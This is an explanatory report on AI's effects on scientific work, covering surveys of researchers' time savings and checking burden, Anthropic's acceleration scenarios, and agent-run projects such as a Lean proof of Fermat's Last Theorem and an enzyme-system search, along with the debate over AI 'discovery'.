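Another Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), used software to examine who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The users came from all occupations. On average, they made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and when the work was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry it out.

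The study also found that, in sessions that produced code, people in software occupations achieved verified success (success that the software could confirm) 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Expertise in the subject mattered more. Across all sessions, novices achieved verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. A biologist who understands her own analysis may therefore manage without a programmer, though a programmer who knows no biology would find it harder to manage without a biologist. Needing fewer programmers would fit the slightly smaller teams that Zhang and colleagues found on AI-assisted papers.

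The link between expertise and success may be weaker than it looks, because a language model judged both from the same conversation. It counted correcting Claude, rather than being corrected by it, as one sign of expertise. A smooth session could make the same person look more expert. Anthropic also can't see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

Some scientists expect to hand over even more of the execution to AI. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist quoted by Google DeepMind, thinks scientists will start the day by reviewing what their agents did overnight, which would make checking a larger part of their work.

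### Time saved and time spent checking

The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

These percentages allow a rough estimate of checking time. If everyone saved seven hours a week and spent as little time checking as their answers allow, 46% spent a quarter of the savings on it, 43% spent a tenth and 11% spent none. Checking would then take about 16% of the savings on average, or just over an hour a week. The true figure must be higher, but we can't tell from the published percentages by how much. If the seven hours are the saving before checking, the net gain is therefore less than six hours.

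How scientists check results depends on their field. In Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu explains that a mathematician checks a proof and a computer scientist reviews code, but a biologist may have to test a prediction in the laboratory. Scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending a larger share of the time they saved on checking than those in any other field.

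Scientists would spend some of this time even without AI. A biologist who thought of a hypothesis herself, for example, would still have to test it. Looking for invented references, however, is work that AI adds. A survey that separated the two would better measure how much time AI saves. Checking AI-written literature reviews is an example of the added work. One researcher told The Scientist that Claude Science assembled reviews much faster than people could, but that his team had to check them carefully for occasional mistakes.

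The 251 scientists in OpenAI's survey estimated a larger benefit. They said they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI at the same quality. Without it, they estimated, coding would take nearly three times as long and developing ideas twice as long.

The estimates from the two surveys could both be right. If AI makes a scientist 1.9 times as fast, work that used to take her about 15 hours a week takes about eight, which saves seven. But both estimates are self-reported, and the programmers in METR's study were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

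OpenAI's forecast is even weaker evidence, because it rests on the expectations of people who had signed up to use ChatGPT. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that scientists imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, and nearly all expected it sooner with AI. About half expected it three to six years sooner, according to 许, which would mean discoveries arriving 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast.

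### A growing backlog of hypotheses

About 41% of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage over the past two years.

Economic models of bottlenecks predict this shift, but more than half of the scientists did not report that their bottleneck had moved to a later stage. Gamble reports that nearly a quarter placed their bottleneck in physical experiments or data collection, including about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering. Backlogs can also grow for other reasons, such as cuts to a laboratory's budget.

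AI can increase the number of discoveries even when the backlog of untested hypotheses grows. For example, a chemistry group that used to come up with 10 hypotheses a month and test 8 might, with AI, come up with 25 and test 12.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| New hypotheses per month | 10 | 25 |
| Hypotheses tested per month | 8 | 12 |
| Added to the backlog per month | 2 | 13 |

The backlog now grows more than six times as fast, but the group also tests 50% more hypotheses than before.

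The longer list helps only if the group can tell which hypotheses are best. Codreanu and colleagues didn't assess their quality, though Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering. He told Gamble that AI could help by scoring them for feasibility, novelty and expected value. Si and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that scoring would help, since reviewers' scores for untested ideas predicted little about how the ideas turned out.

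Automated laboratories could also reduce the backlog by running more tests. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that these laboratories can still run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal work is much harder to automate. They can also be extremely expensive, and a laboratory that can't afford one may benefit more from choosing its experiments better.

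### Wider reading and safer projects

Scientists gave Codreanu and colleagues seemingly conflicting answers about the breadth of their research. According to Gamble, a majority said AI gave them more access to insights from other disciplines. Majorities also reported greater ambition and broader research agendas. Yet nearly half said AI encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work.

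A project can combine distant fields and still carry little risk, for instance when a scientist applies a method from a distant field to a familiar question. An ecologist might learn from AI about software that astronomers use to find faint objects in images, then use it to count the owls she already studies. A similar pattern appears in publication records, where Ding and colleagues found that AI papers often had unusual combinations of references, while Hao and colleagues found that they covered a narrower range of topics.

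Another difference is that the questions about ambition and broader agendas concerned the scientist's field, while the question about safer projects concerned her own work. Most scientists know which projects they have chosen, but few can observe the range of topics across their field. The reports of safer projects are therefore probably more reliable than those of broader agendas.

The survey also records what scientists believe about their fields. Comparing those beliefs with publication records for the same fields and years would test for Messeri and Crockett's illusion of breadth.

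A preference for safer projects could come from the tools or from the scientists. Bao and colleagues found that scientists were most willing to pursue AI-generated hypotheses they thought likely to be true. If AI gives a scientist twenty hypotheses instead of two, she has more safe ones to choose from, even if the tool suggests just as many risky ones. Funding that rewards quick results would strengthen the effect. An experiment that gave scientists the same list of hypotheses but different rewards could show how much the rewards matter.

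### Anthropic's acceleration scenarios

Anthropic also used an economic model to estimate how much AI could increase research output on the same budget. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) gives the results for several fields.

| Field | Today's AI, widely adopted | AI does all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times | 15 to 16 times |
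| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3 to 4 times |

Anthropic presents these as scenarios, not as forecasts or gains that have already happened. The middle column assumes that scientists use today's AI for everything it can do. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that AI could then take over 27% to 52% of the researcher hours in a new project, with a median of 38%. If AI took over half of the hours at almost no cost and the rest stayed the same, the same budget would pay for twice as much research, which is close to the figures for statistics and computer science.

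The last column assumes that AI can do all the work that isn't physical, including choosing the question and interpreting the results. Physical work takes up about 40% of researchers' time in biology, chemistry and materials science. When AI does the other 60%, Benjamin Jones's original formula gives ceilings of 2.5 and 6.3 times, and Anthropic's figure of three to four times lies between them.

The model doesn't fully include the cost of equipment and materials, which could make a large difference. Suppose salaries are two thirds of a laboratory's budget (the average Jones used) and AI does 60% of the work those salaries pay for. That work accounts for 40% of the budget, so the ceiling falls from 2.5 times to about 1.7 if tasks can't replace one another, and from 6.3 to about 2.8 if they partly can. Computer science needs less laboratory equipment, but its experiments can require expensive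 computers.

The scenarios are also of little use for judging the quality of the research, because the model doesn't fully account for the quality of hypotheses. If scientists started 16 times as many projects but chose worse questions, the number of important discoveries would rise by a smaller factor. The estimates also cover only research. SciNet puts teaching, reviewing and other duties at 63% of researchers' time, which leaves about 15 hours for research in a 40-hour week. A scientist whose research became twice as productive would still have about 25 hours of other work, unless AI helped with that too.

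The last column could become relevant if AI becomes able to run whole projects. About 40% of the scientists in Anthropic's survey expected this by 2030 and about 64% by 2035, while 16% thought it would never happen. In biology and biomedicine, the sorting software rated the AI as highly autonomous in 73.3% of Claude Science sessions, compared with 23.7% of ordinary Claude sessions. Scientists probably bring different tasks to a research tool, so the product itself may explain only part of that difference. The ratings also apply to individual tasks, such as running one analysis, whereas a project requires someone to decide which analyses to run and when to stop.

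## Research carried out mostly by AI agents

In a few projects in 2026, AI agents did the work and made many of the decisions about what to do next. The table covers three of these projects.

| | Classification of finite simple groups | Fermat's Last Theorem | Enzyme system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem | The company Axiom Math | An Anthropic researcher | Anthropic's biologists |
| Who steered | Axiom's staff | Mostly the agents, with occasional instructions from people | The agents during the search, people afterwards |
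| Number of agents | Dozens | Dozens | About 950 |
| Who checked | A computer | Other agents, then a computer | People in a laboratory, in part |
| Time | 24 days | 11 days | 21.5 hours for the search |

### Proofs that people had already found

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after spending a year fixing a gap that a reviewer had found in an earlier version. Anthropic's agents rewrote a simplified version of Wiles's proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They didn't look for a new argument. Anthropic notes that people had expected the rewriting to take years.

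Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that a small team set Claude agents to work on a Lean proof of the theorem on 7 August 2026, and that the agents finished it on 17 August. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, wanted to see how far Claude could get. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal but no other Lean code or mathematics. They sometimes commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon.

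People's most important contribution during the project was probably the system that organised the work. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University research group of Peng and Shuze Chen, explains that the agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform the two built with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha. Prove2Me maps which theorems depend on which others, so an agent can see what to prove next. It also describes each theorem in plain language, which makes the theorem easier to find and reuse.

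Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when Claude Code was new, found that the tool could complete many steps of a proof but still needed a human "project manager". Prove2Me later took over part of that job.

The agents also checked one another's work. Before trying to prove a statement, they usually had other agents check whether it was true, which caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's plan, which the second agent then dropped. The agents were worse at estimating time. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the remaining work on a major theorem, and they finished it that evening.

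The result has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. The agents produced about six billion tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 200,000 per theorem. Most of the code isn't yet in a form that Mathlib's maintainers would accept. But Kevin Buzzard, who started a community project at Imperial College London to formalise the same theorem, considers such work robust enough to build on.

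Axiom Math took on a much longer proof, which shows that the list of finite simple groups is complete. A group is a mathematical structure that can describe symmetries, such as the rotations of a square. Klein Project compares the finite simple groups to prime numbers, because mathematicians can build every finite group from them. The proof ran to 15,000 pages, according to Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem*. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, discuss the role of trust and consensus in this work, which spanned generations and countries. Mathematicians were still rewriting the proof by hand in 2015, according to *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015).

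In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (26 October 2026), Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the theorem's proof. Its AI agents had found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Mathematicians already accepted the theorem, so the agents contributed a more reliable proof. People had formulated the theorem and written thousands of pages of argument for it, and Axiom's staff directed the agents.

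### What a computer can check

Lean accepts a statement only if it follows, by fixed rules, from a few axioms or from statements that Lean has already accepted. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person might write 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). Lean also needs a definition of "even" and a proof of the rule for taking out the 2. It checks the steps in the same mechanical way whether a person or an AI agent wrote them.

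Lean can't check whether the statement is the one people meant to prove. If the agents had left some values of n out of the statement, Lean would have accepted a valid proof of a weaker theorem. Anthropic therefore used a program to compare the final statement with Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Proof checkers can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a very short false proof of the same theorem. A later version of Lean fixes the bug. Anthropic also ran its proof through two independent checkers, which gives good protection because a false proof would have to get past all of them.

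A biologist can't check a claim about an enzyme this way. Whether the enzyme copies RNA in a living cell depends on facts that aren't in the DNA database, such as what other molecules are present. Someone has to make the enzyme and test it. Even a careful test may leave doubt, because an enzyme that does nothing in a test tube might work in a cell.

When Claude designed proteins that attach to chosen targets, two outside firms had to make and test them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that this step still takes weeks, whatever software the designer uses. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most recent discoveries made with AI have come in areas where checking is relatively fast. This fits Benjamin Jones's prediction that AI will speed up pure mathematics far more than fields that depend on experiments.

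### An enzyme system found in less than a day

Anthropic set up a biology research group in spring 2026 and announced its first finding on 23 September, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). The group's scientists chose to study reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They had Claude agents examine these enzymes and the DNA around them, using a collection of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins.

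Biologists usually search such collections with software that looks for features they have specified in advance, so it can miss oddities they didn't anticipate. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues wanted to know whether language models would notice these oddities. Their AI agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).

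One of the 20 came from jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. By reading the DNA sequence directly, an agent spotted a series of repeated stretches, each about 200 letters long, next to the gene for the enzyme. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial repeats that led to a widely used method of editing genes.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares Anthropic's announcement with its technical report. In the announcement, Anthropic said its scientists were involved only in the initial prompt and the laboratory work. The technical report describes a larger role. The agents ran the search without human intervention and wrote reports on their findings, but the scientists then directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code.

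The later work showed that the repeats are very active during infection and appear as separate units. It did not show that the enzyme works or what the system does for the virus.

### Whether AI made a discovery

Some biologists objected that the agents had done only the easy part. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that the real discovery lies in working out what such a system does. The head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Anthropic can reply that CRISPR also began as an unexplained repeat, but CRISPR is famous because of what biologists later learned about it, and most unexplained repeats probably won't turn out to be as useful. Feng Zhang of MIT, who reviewed the work for Anthropic, called it intriguing and worth investigating further.

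Another objection is that the pattern wasn't new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years but hadn't published its results. The team had also shared its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), and he wondered whether Anthropic had used it to train its models. Anthropic denies training Claude on users' conversations and says it knew of no published work on the system. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in California, said many researchers already knew about such systems.

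Both sides could be right, because the agents may have found the pattern after Mestre's team did but without help from its data. If so, the agents showed that they could do part of a biologist's job quickly, but they added less to what the field knew than the announcement suggested.

Some of the dispute is about the word "discovery". MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* accepts that narrowing down candidates is valuable, but objects to presenting AI as the discoverer instead of a tool. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, considers the work a major advance because AI did it mostly on its own. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, argue that discovery depends on dealing successfully with a gap in knowledge and doesn't require understanding or self-awareness. By that standard, Claude might qualify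 as a discoverer of the repeats, though not of their function.

The agents took over the search and much of the coding, while people chose the family of enzymes, directed the later analysis and ran the experiments.

### Old problems and new questions

In mathematics, the best-known successes answer questions that people had already asked. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes two of them, faster methods for multiplying whole numbers and for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Both need very slightly fewer than n log n steps, where n is the size of the problem. Computer scientists had widely believed that multiplication required at least n log n steps.

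In November OpenAI settled how fast a Fourier transform can be computed in the standard model of such calculations. For n data points, the number of steps is about n times the square root of log n, according to Maier (2026) in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*. With a million data points, log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the number of steps falls from about 20 million to 4.5 million. This ignores constant factors, which could make the new method slower in practice. The result answers a question that computer scientists had long been asking.

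Other cases follow the same pattern. Anthropic reports that agents are solving several problems a month left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which had been open for decades. The Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to prove in November 2026, dates from 1859. Most earlier AI discoveries were also progress on very difficult but well-understood computational problems, according to RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025).

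Well-known problems come with a clear test of success, and solving one attracts attention. Companies therefore have a reason to use AI agents on these problems and to announce the results, so the public cases may give a misleading picture of what agents do the rest of the time.

The enzyme search came closest to raising a new question, since nobody had told the agents to look for those repeats. But people had chosen where to look, and Mestre's team was already studying the system. A better test would be to take a random sample of papers produced mostly by agents and check whether anyone had asked each paper's question in print before the project began.

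AI agents could widen or narrow the range of questions mathematicians study. If agents solve old problems, mathematicians may have more time to pose new ones. But if researchers favour questions whose answers a computer can check, that would be another streetlight effect.

### Early-career mathematicians

Early-career researchers have the most reason to care which problems AI agents will solve next. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

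Brandenberger and colleagues published the survey in late October, but almost all the respondents had answered before OpenAI's release on 6 October, so the figure might be higher today. If the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 5 or 6 percentage points. Selection bias could matter more, because worried people may be more likely to respond. The respondents were also predicting their own careers, and many may stay after all.

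Worse career prospects could change which topics doctoral students choose. Suppose a student expects to need three years for a well-known problem and thinks there is a 30% chance each year that an agent will solve it first. By her estimate, the problem has a 34% chance (0.7³) of still being open after three years. She might prefer a question nobody else has asked, a subject where AI does badly, or a project that uses agents herself. The first choice would tend to widen the range of topics in mathematics, while the others could narrow it. Comparing thesis topics from before and after 2026 would show which choice is most common.

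### Failures and costs

The number of successes doesn't reveal how often agents succeed. Suppose a company announces 300 solved problems and each attempt costs $2,000.

| Problems attempted | Success rate | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60% | $3,333 |
| 5,000 | 6% | $33,333 |

The announcement could be the same in both cases. Working out the rate requires a list of all the problems attempted, preferably drawn up before the agents started. In the enzyme project, biologists could follow up all 20 selected candidates and count how many were both new and functional.

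The resources needed also vary widely between projects. Anthropic's researchers formalised another known result, Vinogradov's theorem on sums of three primes, in three days with three personal Claude subscriptions. The Fermat project needed billions of tokens. A full account of the resources behind it would include the failed attempts, the time spent building Prove2Me and the human work in the libraries the project used.

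These cases also can't establish how much agents speed up science as a whole. Many fields, unlike mathematics, need laboratories. In the enzyme project, the search took less than a day, but months after the group formed, its scientists still didn't know what the system does.
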